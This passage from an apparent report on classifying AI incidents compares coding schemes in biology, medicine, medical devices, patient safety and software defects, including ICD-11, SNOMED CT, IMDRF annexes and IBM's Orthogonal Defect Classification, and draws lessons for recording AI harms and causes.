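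The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its three "aspects", which work as facets. A molecular function is something a single gene product, usually a protein, does by itself, such as binding to DNA to switch on other genes. A biological process is a larger programme that many gene products carry out together, such as copying DNA. A cellular component is either the place where a gene product acts, such as the mitochondrion, or a stable complex it belongs to. Curators link each gene product to terms from these aspects and record the evidence for each link.

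The separation makes a calculation called enrichment analysis more informative. Suppose an experiment finds 300 genes that are unusually active in a tumour. If 200 of about 20,000 human genes have a link to DNA replication, chance alone would put about three of those 200 among the active genes. If the experiment finds 24, replication genes are eight times over-represented. The probability of getting at least 24 by chance is

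P(X ≥ 24) = Σ C(200, i) × C(19,800, 300 − i) / C(20,000, 300), summed from i = 24 to 200,

which is far below one in a billion. A researcher can run the same test on each aspect to learn whether the active genes share an activity, a process or a location.

An analyst could test in the same way whether financial loss is over-represented among voice-cloning incidents. But the biologist compares the active genes with a nearly complete list of human genes, and nobody has a list of all the AI systems in use. The analyst's result would therefore describe the records in the database, not how risky voice cloning is.

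Missing values are a problem even in this well-funded project. In the latest set of reviewed annotations, 84% of human protein-coding genes have at least one term, but only 47% have terms in all three aspects. A cross-tabulation of all three therefore excludes more than half of the genes.

Editors also have to maintain the boundaries between the aspects. In the three years to July 2025, they added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total. Some of the retired terms were in the wrong aspect, such as "histone H2A acetylation", which was listed as a process although it describes a molecular function. Others combined several concepts in one term, such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus", which curators now express by linking simpler terms in a model.

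Those models also record how a protein's terms relate to each other. *CUILESS2016* points out that curators long gave one protein several terms without recording these relations. If a protein did two jobs in two places, the annotations did not show which job belonged to which place. The incident that injures a cyclist and wrecks a van has the same problem when its harm types and severities are stored as unlinked tags. By July 2025 the project had 1,571 linked models, nearly five times as many as three years earlier.

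### Rules that block bad combinations

SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for electronic health records, has over 360,000 concepts but still cannot cover everything a doctor might write. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* gives the example of metal allergies. The vocabulary lists 1,575 metals but only 43 allergies to specific metals. Users can fill such gaps by combining existing concepts.

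SNOMED CT defines a concept by its attributes. Each attribute has a domain (the concepts it can describe) and a range (the values it can take). According to SNOMED International's *Clinical Finding Attributes Summary*, the attribute "finding site" accepts only body structures. Its *SNOMED CT Postcoordination Guide* writes oedema (swelling from fluid) of the right lung as "Oedema : Finding site = Right lung structure". Software can reject an expression that gives "penicillin" as the finding site, because penicillin is not a body structure. The *SNOMED CT Machine Readable Concept Model* (2026), also from SNOMED International, lets editors limit how often an attribute may appear and choose whether a breach causes an error or only a warning. These rules check whether a value is of the right kind, not whether it is true, so an expression that names the wrong lung will pass.

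Two people can follow the rules and still write the same thing differently. The guide expresses pain in the left arm as "Pain in upper limb : Laterality = Left". A clinician might instead start from "Pain" and enter "Left upper limb structure" as the finding site. A plain text search for one expression would miss the other. SNOMED CT handles this with a classifier, a program that uses the logical definitions of concepts to work out which expressions are equivalent and which are subtypes of others. The first expression may need to be rewritten before it is classified, because laterality strictly describes the arm, not the pain.

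The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), from the World Health Organization, has a different purpose. Countries use it mainly for statistics on illness and death. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022 and has two types of code. A stem code can stand alone, while an extension code only adds detail to a stem. Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, work through the case of a patient who trips over a loose rug at home and breaks a hip. The full entry is NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266, which breaks down as follows:

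| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NC72.30 | Stem | Fracture of the upper femur (intertrochanteric) |
| XK9K | Extension | Right |
| XJ5V7 | Extension | Transverse fracture |
| XJ44E | Extension | Closed fracture |
| PA60 | Stem | Unintentional fall from less than one metre |
| XE3WK | Extension | Rug, mat or loose carpet |
| XE266 | Extension | Home |

An ampersand attaches a detail to its stem, and a slash joins one stem to another, so "right" stays with the hip and "home" with the fall. A patient with two injuries gets two such clusters, and the coder repeats the fall in both. Coders in a Chinese pilot found this repetition took substantial effort. An incident database that gives each harm its own row should let software copy the shared details.

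ICD-11 also has "sanctioning rules", large look-up tables of combinations that already have a single code. If a coder combines "fracture of forearm, unspecified" with "shaft of ulna", the software substitutes the code for a fracture of the shaft of the ulna. But the tables have gaps. Mabon and colleagues found that a coder could record diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, either with its own code plus one for type 2 diabetes or with "retinopathy, unspecified" plus the same diabetes code. A count of the specific code would miss every patient coded the second way.

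The duplicate exists because the list contains both a compound and its parts. An incident scheme would have the same problem if it stored "robocall scam" as a value alongside "automated calls" and "fraud" instead of keeping it as a search term.

### How accurately people combine codes

The best measurements come from a national pilot of ICD-11 in China. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an exam that hospital coders took after two days of online training. The researchers picked one coder at random from each of 58 hospitals and compared their answers to 25 short cases with an agreed standard. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

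| Exam cases | Main code correct | Whole entry correct | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No combination needed (7) | 93.7% | 91.4% | 0.852 |
| Combination needed (18) | 91.6% | 79.1% | 0.761 |

Coders chose the main code almost equally well for both groups, and most of the drop came from the additional codes. About two-thirds of the errors in combining codes were omissions, 31% were wrong values and 3% were redundant ones.

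Coders did much worse than average on the case most like an AI incident. A patient lost hearing after a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, and coders had to record the harm, its cause and how the cause operated. 51.7% got the whole entry right. Of the 47 who identified the harm, 17 left out or misidentified one of the other parts. This is one case, and the format was new to the coders, but it suggests that people find it easier to say what the harm was than how it came about.

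Omissions were also the most common error in main diagnoses in a 2025 pilot in Chile with 457 hospital discharges. *ICD-11 and diabetes* reports that reviewers found 33 such errors, and 97% of them were missing additional codes. The design of ICD-11 probably contributes a lot to this, because many additions are optional and a coder can finish without noticing them. An incident form can require an answer for every facet, with "unknown" as one of the options.

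Adding facets makes a record less likely to be entirely correct, even if coders are equally accurate on each one. If a coder is right 95% of the time on each of six independent facets, all six will be right in only 74% of records (0.95⁶). *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* makes the same point about agreement, since each added code lowers the chance that a second coder will choose the same sequence. But an analyst who counts harm types needs only that facet to be correct, and one who combines two facets needs only those two to be correct. Agreement on the whole record is therefore too strict a test for most uses of a faceted scheme, and its designers should report agreement for each facet separately.

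Agreement on SNOMED CT is lower, although the available figures do not isolate the effect of combining concepts. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, two annotators' codes fully matched each other and a reference standard for 21.6% of text chunks. The same article cites a comparison in which three professional coding companies agreed on 33% of concepts, and a study in which three physicians agreed fully on 44% with one search tool and 53% with another. The physicians' results suggest that software can make a large difference. So does the web-based study, in which coders agreed more often once the software suggested codes that experts had already used. Those coders also began to choose single ready-made concepts much more often instead of building their own.

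There is less evidence on how long coding takes. The Chinese hospitals worried that combining codes manually would slow their coders, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare coding times under the old and new versions. They recommend having coders process the same records in both. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2022) included the time needed to code a complete inpatient chart in their test of a draft of ICD-11. The number of codes per case gives a rough idea of the extra work, and in another Chinese pilot some cases needed as many as eight.

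Use of combination also varies in practice. Coders at 56 Chinese hospitals recorded 3.7 million diagnoses in ICD-11 within two months, so the system can work at scale, at least in leading hospitals with official backing. *Improvements in Neoplasm Classification in the International Classification of Diseases, Eleventh Revision* reports that 60.5% of 3,576 Chinese tumour codes used combination when mapped to ICD-11, mostly to specify the part of the body. According to *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, most software that assigns SNOMED CT codes to free text does not combine concepts. In German infectious disease reporting, each organisation can decide whether to combine them, and *Digitalization of the Mandatory Notifications System for Infectious Diseases in Germany* warns that this could make data hard to exchange between systems. An incident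 scheme would face the same risk if each contributing group chose which facets to fill in.

### Revising a list without spoiling old records

In 1998 the medical informatician James Cimino published twelve requirements, or desiderata, for medical vocabularies. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* describes them as foundational. Several concern what happens when a vocabulary changes.

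Under the principle of concept permanence, a term never changes its meaning or disappears. The Gene Ontology's editors stopped merging terms in 2022. They now mark an outdated term as obsolete and add a pointer to its replacement if there is one. SNOMED International's guide applies the same principle to expressions that combine terms. A database keeps the clinician's original expression unchanged and stores any recalculated form separately, with its date and the edition of the vocabulary that produced it.

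A pointer from an old term to its replacement is not enough when the old term is split into several. When the Gene Ontology retired "methylated histone binding" and related terms, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand because the right replacement depended on what each protein did to the histone. An incident database that split "fraud" into investment scams and impersonation scams would need a similar review of its existing fraud records.

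Cimino also wanted identifiers to carry no meaning. The Gene Ontology's code for DNA replication, GO:0006261, doesn't show where the term belongs in the hierarchy. Suppose an incident scheme instead numbers voice cloning 3.2 because it is the second item under "3. Audio". If editors later move it to a class of impersonation tools, they must either change the code, which breaks old links, or keep a number that points to the wrong class.

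A vocabulary must also let a term have several parents. Bacterial pneumonia is both an infection and a lung disease, and doctors may look for it under either. But a disease with two parents would count twice in statistics. ICD-11 solves this with two layers: a large underlying network in which a disease can have several parents, and a statistical list in which it has one place. An incident database could likewise let people find voice assistants under both "speech systems" and "chatbots", but count them under only one in its published totals.

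Cimino's rejection of "not elsewhere classified" seems to conflict with statistical practice. SNOMED International's *Out of Scope* tells editors to refuse any concept containing that phrase or "not otherwise specified". A contributor to the forum thread *How to represent "other" for coded values* explains that the meaning of such a concept depends on its sibling codes. Adding a sibling therefore changes what "other" means, which violates permanence. ICD-11 still has codes such as "uneven surface, not elsewhere classified", because a statistical list needs a place for every case.

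Suppose, for example, that a database adopted a list of AI methods in 2016 with decision trees, support vector machines, convolutional networks, recurrent networks and "other". Transformers appeared the following year. By the end of 2022, coders had put 200 incidents under "other", of which 150 involved transformers. In 2023 the editors added "transformer" to the list. A chart would show transformer incidents starting in 2023 and a sudden fall in "other", although neither happened. To correct the chart, someone would have to reopen all 200 records, because the code "other" does not identify which 150 involved transformers.

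The editors could have avoided much of this by including "neural network" as a parent of the two network types. A transformer is a neural network, so coders could have used the parent term, and that code would still be correct today. The editors would then need to reopen only the records coded with the parent term. The editors could also have asked coders to write down what "other" stood for, since a note that says "GPT-3" lets software find the record later. With both precautions, "other" becomes a temporary category for one version of the list, and each record needs to state which version the coder used.

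*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary of AI risks built while European legislators were still writing the AI Act, which went through seven versions. The team found that the main concepts, such as purpose, risk source and impact, stayed largely intact while the specific terms beneath them kept growing in number. They therefore split their work into a small core, AIRO, and a separate vocabulary of values, VAIR. When legislators changed the list of high-risk uses, the team kept the dropped purposes in VAIR so that older descriptions remained valid. AIRO also separates a system's technique from its capability, so a record of a system's ability to recognise faces should stay useful after the technique behind it is no longer used.

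### Processes, objects and dispositions

Facet analysts usually start from the terms in a literature and the needs of its readers, whereas realist ontologists start by asking what kinds of thing exist. The philosopher Barry Smith and others developed the best-known realist framework, Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which became an international standard in 2021. BFO separates processes, which unfold over time, from things that persist through time, including objects and the qualities, roles and dispositions that depend on them. A disposition is a tendency that may never take effect, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops.

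Many biological ontologies use BFO as their top level. The OBO Foundry, a collaboration that includes the Gene Ontology, asks its members to cover separate subjects and reuse each other's terms, so the fullest edition of the Gene Ontology takes its terms for chemicals, cell types and anatomy from other ontologies.

For the delivery robot that ran over a pedestrian's foot, the two methods mostly agree. The robot is an object, the collision is a process, and "deployer" is a role the company has in this case. Facet analysis divides the case the same way, and both methods would keep "chatbot" and "fraud" in separate lists. SNOMED CT has a similar check. *SNOMED CT standard ontology based on the ontology for general medical science* explains that when a user joins two main concepts directly, as in "kidney biopsy" plus "needle biopsy", both must come from the same top-level hierarchy.

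BFO adds a clear place for dispositions, which the librarians' thirteen categories cover only under "property". If the robot tends to overlook people in dark clothing, that flaw existed before the collision and remains afterwards, so it should have an entry separate from the collision's. A hazard report can then describe the flaw without inventing an event.

BFO is less helpful on other points. The Gene Ontology defines a molecular function as a kind of process, so molecular functions and biological processes both fall under BFO's single category of processes. Biologists separate them because one gene product's action differs in scale from a programme that involves many. Near harm is also awkward to classify. In the Taiwanese romance scam, the man lost no money, so a realist has no loss to classify and must describe the attempt and the bank's intervention instead, but a facet can have the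 value "harm prevented". BFO is therefore most useful for checking that the values in a list are the same kind of thing, but it cannot be used to decide which lists an incident database needs.

### Ontologies for AI risk

AIRO is one of the few AI risk ontologies applied to incident records. It has 56 classes and 61 relation types, and VAIR adds 402 narrower classes. Golpayegani and colleagues used both to describe an invented exam-monitoring system and two real cases from the AIAAIC Repository. In one, Uber's facial recognition repeatedly failed to verify drivers, many of them from ethnic minorities, and some lost their work. The other concerned VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how likely a domestic violence victim is to be attacked again.

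VioGén shows why AIRO separates the source of a risk from its consequence and its impact. The system's questionnaire had ambiguous questions, which are a risk source. An inaccurate score is a consequence, and a victim left without police protection is the impact. Officers could raise the score, which counts as a control, but an external audit found that they mostly accepted the one the system gave. With a single "cause" field, whoever recorded the incident would have to choose between the questionnaire and the officers' reliance on the score.

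Two cases are too few to show that the ontology works for a whole database. The team chose incidents with detailed documentation, which many press-based records lack, and reports no test of whether other coders would describe them the same way. AIRO's rules are also looser than SNOMED CT's. For instance, the relation "has risk" has no specified domain, so the ontology itself would not stop someone from attaching a risk to a regulation. The team left such relations open to make the ontology flexible.

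An automated checker also warned that some classes were not declared mutually exclusive. Golpayegani and colleagues left them that way because the classes can share members, as when a bank both builds and uses a credit model.

Other researchers have used the ontology mainly for legal compliance and risk management. Golpayegani and colleagues counted 22 works that reused AIRO and eight that reused VAIR, among 121 that cite the original AIRO and VAIR papers. In one of these, researchers at Nokia Bell Labs put the definitions into prompts for a language model that analysed the harms in AI incidents.

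## How medical device, patient safety and software defect records are coded

People who deal with faulty medical devices, hospital accidents and software bugs usually know what went wrong before they know why. Each field has used a scheme that records the two separately. These schemes are the closest working precedents for an AI incident database, although the people who supply their data know far more about each case than most journalists do.

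### Seven lists for one device failure

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. In *Adverse Event Terminology and Coding Working Group*, Pressly and Hanson (2025) report that the IMDRF set up a working group on adverse events in 2015, which had published every part of a shared terminology by 2020. The consultancy Emergo by UL reports that all IMDRF members except China and Russia have fully implemented the terminology. In Europe, reports of serious incidents must include the terminology's device problem codes (Casus Consulting, 2025).

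*IMDRF terminologies for categorized Adverse Event Reporting (AER)* (IMDRF, 2020) divides its terms into seven lists called annexes. The examples below come from IMDRF's coding guide, *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (2026).

| Annex | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Device problem | What did people observe the device do wrong? | Break (A0401) |
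| B. Type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Analysis of production records (B14) |
| C. Investigation findings | What did the investigation find? | Leakage/seal (C0703) |
| D. Investigation conclusion | What was the root cause? | Cause traced to manufacturing (D03) |
| E. Clinical signs, symptoms and conditions | What condition did the affected person develop? | Concussion (E0108) |
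| F. Health impact | What were the consequences for that person? | Prolonged surgery (F1908) |
| G. Component | Which part of the device was involved? | Battery (G02002) |

The letter in each code identifies the annex, and each pair of digits after it adds a level of detail. For example, A0908 covers incorrect or imprecise results, and A090803 beneath it covers false negatives. Coders choose the most detailed term that the facts support, and analysts can count at a broader level by ignoring the last digits. Annex G uses three digits for its second level because devices have so many parts.

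IMDRF codes show a term's place in the hierarchy, which breaks Cimino's rule that identifiers should carry no meaning. A term that moves to a different parent therefore needs a new code. IMDRF marks the old code inactive but keeps it for reference, so older reports remain readable.

IMDRF expects at least one code from every annex, and often several. A fungal eye infection gets two codes, "fungal infection" and "eye infections", because no single term covers both. A punctured cornea has its own term, so the coder must use that instead of combining "eye injury" with "perforation". Requiring the single term where there is one avoids duplicates like ICD-11's two codings of diabetic retinopathy, but only if coders know the term exists.

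Some of the lists also need precedence rules. If a component fits several sections of Annex G, the coder uses the first that applies, in the order safety, measurement, optical, biological and chemical, electrical and magnetic, mechanical. If a patient has both a minor and a serious injury, the coder records only the serious one under health impact, so these records undercount minor injuries.

### The observed problem and its cause

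IMDRF asks coders to describe the device problem in "observational language" and leave out possible causes. Suppose a device sounds a low-battery alarm and shuts down, although someone had charged it that morning. The alarm worked correctly, so the coder leaves it out and records premature battery discharge and unexpected shutdown. In another of the guide's cases, doctors removed an implant because its battery had run down early, and the manufacturer traced this to a faulty capacitor. The coded component changes from "battery" in the first report to "capacitor" in the last, but the device problem is still premature discharge.

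Coding the problem separately from the conclusion is especially useful when nobody finds a cause. In one example in IMDRF's guide, a woman said her powered wheelchair had started rolling into a busy intersection by itself. She steered away, went over the kerb and fell out. The manufacturer found no fault that would explain the movement, though the brakes were overdue for maintenance. The guide codes the problem as "unintended movement" and the conclusion as "cause not established". It leaves the brakes out because they were not directly related to the root cause. If the form had only one field for what went wrong, a coder might well have entered "poor maintenance".

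The same worked example mistakenly enters D15, a conclusion code, under investigation findings and gives no findings code, although the rules require a code from every annex. The letter at the start of the code makes the mistake easy to see, and software could reject such an entry automatically.

Coders may still correct an observation when they learn more about what happened. One manufacturer first heard only that a ventilator was "inoperative", and later that it had kept restarting without finishing startup. The guide replaces the code "insufficient device problem information" with "failure to power up", because the new information describes the event, not its cause.

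The two health annexes exclude causes less strictly. Coders may record a harm there only if they can confirm that it is related to the device, so each code includes a causal judgement. A case first coded as "death" could therefore end as "no health consequences or impact" once the manufacturer had ruled out the device, as if the patient had recovered. The IMDRF (2024) release notes list a new code, F29, which the guide defines as a death not related to the reported event.

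IMDRF also has separate codes for the different reasons an answer may be missing. A coder can record that there is too little information (A26), that the terminology has no suitable term (A27), that the results of an investigation are pending (C21) or that no component term applies (G07001). A manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can submit a fully coded report, and the regulator can see that it did not skip the fields. The final report may not contain codes for pending answers. An AI incident database would benefit from the same distinctions, since a blank field could mean either that nobody has investigated or that the investigation found nothing.

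### An AI failure, coded twice

In one of the guide's examples, AI software flags chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia so that doctors review them sooner. The software missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The diagnosis came late, and the patient deteriorated and went into intensive care. The investigation found that the training data included too few elderly patients with several illnesses, so the software had classified patterns common in COPD as normal variation.

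The guide gives codes only for the completed case. The middle column below applies the guide's rules to a first report, assuming the doctors have not yet confirmed that the delay made the illness worse.

| Annex | First report | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A. Device problem | False negative result (A090803) | False negative result (A090803) |
| B. Type of investigation | Not yet determined (B21) | Event history log review (B24); analysis of information from user or third party (B15) |
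| C. Findings | Results pending (C21) | AI training/validation problem identified (C1010) |
| D. Conclusion | Not yet available (D16) | Cause traced to AI training/validation process (D19) |
| E. Clinical signs | Insufficient information (E2401) | Pneumonia (E0733) |
| F. Health impact | Misdiagnosis (F13); delay to diagnosis (F04); delay to treatment (F05) | The same three, plus disease progression (F30) and exacerbation of existing condition (F07) |
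| G. Component | Computer software (G02008) | Computer software (G02008) |

The device problem is the same in both reports, so a regulator can count false negatives from the first day without revising the count once the cause is known. An "observed" problem may become apparent only later, since someone had to diagnose the pneumonia before anyone could call the result a false negative. The term does not record why the software missed the pneumonia.

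The other annexes work less well. The patient already had pneumonia when the software read the X-ray, and IMDRF tells coders not to record conditions that existed before the event. But the guide still uses the pneumonia code, E0733, because the symptoms got worse. A count of E0733 will therefore mix patients who caught pneumonia from a device with patients whose pneumonia a device missed.

Annex F uses five codes to describe one chain of events, from the wrong result to the worsening illness, so a regulator who adds up the annex's codes will count the X-ray case five times. The list has more than one characteristic of division: death is an outcome for the patient, surgical intervention is a response by doctors, and misdiagnosis is an error in care.

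The codes also don't record that the fault appeared only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. An AI developer would want to know this, but none of the seven annexes has a place for it or for the group of patients at risk. IMDRF has also chosen, for now, not to cover whether a problem affects one device or many. This omission matters more for software than for a broken hip implant, because every hospital with version 2.3 has the same fault.

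### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

IMDRF has made many changes to its terminology in annual revisions, although in 2020 it did not expect to change it often, because every change forces manufacturers, hospitals and regulators to reprogram their systems. *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) reports that the 2025 revision added 36 terms, changed 56 and retired eight. The revision affected the types of investigation most, increasing their number from 24 to 31.

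Japan's regulator, PMDA, describes the new types of investigation, which include analysing images and checking a product's labelling. Two of them fail the test that each term should be a kind of the term above it, because they are reasons why an investigation could not take place. B28 means the device went missing on its way back to the manufacturer, and B29 means device data such as software logs were not available. Both are still useful to record, and B29 would apply to many AI incidents.

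In its 2026 revision, IMDRF added 40 terms, modified 171 and retired four (IMDRF, 2026). Of the new terms, 28 are clinical signs and none are device problems, though 43 of the modified terms are. One new term, C1902, means that the investigation ruled out a device problem. The guide's example is a defibrillator that correctly gave no shock to a patient who then died. Coders can now distinguish such a case from one with no findings available.

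IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) gives a smaller total of 128 accepted changes from 380 requests, but this omits the 85 modified terms in Annex E and two retirements. The update also announces a mapping from the upper levels of Annex A to MedDRA, an established medical dictionary for regulators.

Two of the retired terms, D1401 and D1402, were added only in 2024. A chart of conclusions over time would show them appear and vanish within two years, regardless of what happened to the devices. Changes to a term's definition are harder to notice because the code stays the same. If the new definition is broader, the term's count can rise even when the number of failures doesn't.

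### The WHO's ten classes for patient safety

In many hospital incidents, no device fails. A nurse may give the wrong dose, or a referral may get lost. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for an International Classification for Patient Safety, with ten main classes. The table applies these classes to a case in an English prison from *Patient safety in prisons* (McFadzean, Davies and colleagues, 2023). A patient ran out of epilepsy medicine and told the nurses, but there was no prescription to renew. The nurses obtained one and faxed it to the pharmacy, which didn't have the medicine in stock that day. The medicine arrived two days later, and the patient had three seizures.

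| WHO class | In this case |
|---|---|
| Incident type | Patient did not receive medicine |
| Patient outcomes | Three seizures |
| Patient characteristics | Prisoner who takes epilepsy medicine |
| Incident characteristics | Took place in a prison |
| Contributing factors or hazards | No prescription in place; pharmacy out of stock |
| Organisational outcomes | Not stated |
| Detection | Patient told the nurses |
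| Mitigating factors | Nurses chased the prescription, but too late |
| Ameliorating actions | Not stated |
| Actions taken to reduce risk | Not stated |

A mitigating factor limits or prevents harm while the incident is unfolding, whereas an ameliorating action makes up for harm afterwards. AI incident databases have few equivalents to the classes for detection and mitigation. The bank staff who recognised the fake photographs in the Taiwanese romance scam would be recorded under both. A record with these fields would show who stopped the harm. McFadzean and colleagues found that staff or patients had detected or mitigated about a fifth of the medication incidents in their sample.

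The WHO records incident type separately from contributing factors because the same factor can lead to different types of incident. A prison lockdown, for example, can stop some prisoners from collecting their medicine and cause others to miss hospital appointments. Separate lists let an analyst count all the incidents that lockdowns contributed to, whatever their type.

McFadzean and colleagues coded 3,652 incident reports from English prisons between April 2018 and March 2019, using a Cardiff University scheme that follows the WHO's. The scheme has separate codes for incident type, contributing factors, outcome and severity. The coders used only what a report explicitly stated. They could identify at least one contributing factor in 82% of the reports and an outcome in 76%. When prisoners could not get to a healthcare professional, the most common contributing factors were too few staff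 (154) and security barriers such as lockdowns (148).

Even so, the lists overlap. Self-harm is both the most common incident type, with 1,019 cases, and the most common outcome, with 1,095. A cross-tabulation of type against outcome would show a very strong link, but only because both codes describe the same event. AI incident schemes risk the same problem if they list "privacy violation" as both a type of event and a type of harm.

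The Cardiff scheme also records "contributory incidents", which lead to other incidents. When an electronic record system failed in one prison, staff could not see prescriptions and patients got their medicine late. The failure is both an incident and a cause of the late medicine. "Cause" is therefore a role, much like "deployer", and a database can represent it as a link between two events.

### Classifying software defects by how programmers fix them

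Software engineers at IBM wanted to learn from defects while a product was still in development, when they could still change course. They could have asked programmers at which stage each defect had entered the product. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, rejected this question because it collects opinions. Instead, they asked the programmer who had just corrected a defect what the correction was. Their method, known as ODC, has eight defect types:

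| Defect type | What the programmer had to correct |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability or interface, which requires a formal design change |
| Interface | How a component interacts with other components or device drivers |
| Algorithm | How the program carries out a task, without a design change |
| Checking | Missing or faulty validation of data before use |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a wrong starting value |
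| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in libraries, change management or version control |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |

The programmer also records whether something was missing or incorrect. A separate attribute, the trigger, is the condition that made the defect surface. If a program fails to check a value before using it, the defect type is "checking" whatever the circumstances, but the trigger depends on whether the defect first appears when the system recovers from a crash or when a customer installs the program on new hardware. A manager can use the type to assess the development process, and the trigger to find conditions that customers created but the tests did not.

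Chillarege and colleagues set two conditions for a useful classification. The necessary condition is that the classes describe what a defect means and can each be related to stages of the development process. For example, a function defect points to high-level design and a timing defect to low-level design, no matter which test exposes the defect. The sufficient condition is that the values "form a spanning set over the process sub-space", meaning that every part of the process that managers want to judge has a defect type that points to it.

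Librarians call facets "orthogonal" when their values combine freely, while Chillarege and colleagues use the word to mean that the values of one attribute are distinct and mutually exclusive. Together, their requirements resemble the librarians' demand for exclusive and exhaustive values, but Chillarege and colleagues also require that a class help explain something. A list of weekdays would fail their necessary condition, as it fails Mill's test.

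They acknowledged that nobody can guarantee the sufficient condition in advance. The first pilot used five defect types, and work with an IBM programming laboratory expanded these to eight. Some of the new types covered defects that the first product could not have had. For example, it had no timing defects because it ran its operations one at a time.

### How a shift in the distribution gives a warning

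For each stage of development, an analyst calculates the share of defects that belongs to each type. In a healthy project, function defects should make up a large share early on and a very small share by system test, the final check of the whole product. If they are still common then, the team has started system test too early. The defect type also suggests the remedy, in this case another design review instead of more testing.

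Defect counts from several stages are more informative than a count from one stage. Chillarege and colleagues classified the number of function defects as high or low at design inspection, function test and system test. A high, low, high sequence implies that the design is still faulty and that the function test probably missed defects it should have caught. The threshold for high depends on experience with earlier projects.

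One defect type's share of the total can rise simply because other types decline. If ten of 100 defects are function defects at one stage and ten of 20 at the next, their share has gone from 10% to 50% though their number is unchanged. Analysts therefore need the counts as well as the shares. Similarly, a growing share of deepfake cases among AI incidents could come from a fall in other reports.

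### What the pilots found and left unproved

The main pilot examined a software component that IBM already knew had gone badly. The researchers split its history into four periods and classified samples of defects from each. In the last period, roughly the system test, the total number of defects almost doubled, and function defects rose to nearly half of them. Because the total also grew, this share probably didn't rise only because other types had become rarer. A manager who saw these figures at the time would have had good reason to reopen the design.

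Classifying defects by trigger also showed that boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what a program can handle, were the main trigger for a class of memory errors in MVS, an IBM operating system. Engineers had believed the main trigger was timing, but it had triggered only 12.4% of these errors. This suggested inspecting the code more closely instead of testing on more kinds of hardware.

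In another case, reviewers found no interface defects by checking a design's compatibility with other products, although the product interacted with many of them. The review team turned out to have nobody with experience across products, and it held a second review.

The method also took little time to learn and use. Chillarege and colleagues measured from less than one minute to four minutes per defect, after training classes of about three hours. In *ODC Properties*, Chillarege (2010) later gave a range of two to five minutes.

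These results show that the distributions can fit what happened in a project, but they are weak evidence that ODC improves software. The researchers chose the main case because they already knew it had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often the method raises a false alarm. IBM had introduced ODC only within the previous year, and the researchers had not yet followed any product from start to finish. They pieced together the healthy and unhealthy patterns from snapshots of different stages. They had not calibrated the trigger distributions from the reviews, and they do not report whether the second design review found the missing defects. They also did not compare teams that used ODC with teams that did not, and they were assessing their own method.

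### From inside reports to press reports

All three schemes depend on people close to the event. IMDRF wrote its terminology for those legally required to report and for the regulators who receive their reports. A manufacturer can often examine the device. IBM's programmers had just repaired the defect they were classifying, and the prison reports came from the services where the incidents happened. Most AI incident records start from a news article, whose writer usually hasn't seen the system's logs or training data.

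A coder working from news reports can often fill in the observed problem, the harm and the kind of system. In most records, the codes from the investigation, findings and conclusion annexes would be placeholders, and many would never be replaced. The placeholders are still useful because they keep coders from guessing and show how few incidents have an established cause. A database could reduce the three annexes to two fields, one for the cause and one for its status, with status values such as "not investigated", "under investigation", "established" and "investigated but not established".

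News reports also contain causes proposed by outsiders, for which IMDRF has no code. For example, a professor may tell a reporter that a chatbot's bad advice probably came from its training data. The database should record both the cause and who proposed it. This would be useful for official investigations too, since manufacturers have an interest in the result. In the guide's example of a broken hip implant, the manufacturer found nothing wrong with production and concluded that the patient had failed to follow the instructions, which advise against sport.

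ODC's defect types transfer poorly to AI failures because they describe corrections to code, whereas a developer may respond to an AI failure by retraining the model, adding a filter or withdrawing the product. A facet for the response could record these actions, but it would be weaker evidence of the cause than ODC's types are, because a company can add a filter without knowing why the model failed.

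Triggers are more promising. Chillarege and colleagues note that customer engineers can identify a defect's trigger before anyone has fixed the defect. News reports often describe triggering conditions too, such as heavy rain before a car crash or a very long conversation before a chatbot gave dangerous advice. A developer could compare the triggers in public incidents with the conditions in its own tests to look for ones it has not tested. It does not need a representative sample of incidents for this, but it would need one to judge whether a trigger is becoming more common, and press coverage cannot provide it.

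AI-enabled medical devices are a partial exception because device regulations already apply to them. If the chest X-ray case appeared in a public AI database, an editor with the manufacturer's final report could copy the cause from it. But records like this would make medical AI look unusually prone to training-data problems compared with chatbots, whose makers may never have had to look for them. An analyst who compares causes across sectors should therefore include only incidents that someone has investigated, and state how many that leaves in each sector.

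## Harm and risk categories in AI databases and laws, tested against the rules

Harm is often the easiest part of an AI incident for outsiders to see, and most incident databases have a list of harm categories. Testing such a list against the rules of facet analysis means checking whether it follows one characteristic of division, whether its values are mutually exclusive and for which unit of classification, and whether it leaves out anything an analyst would need.

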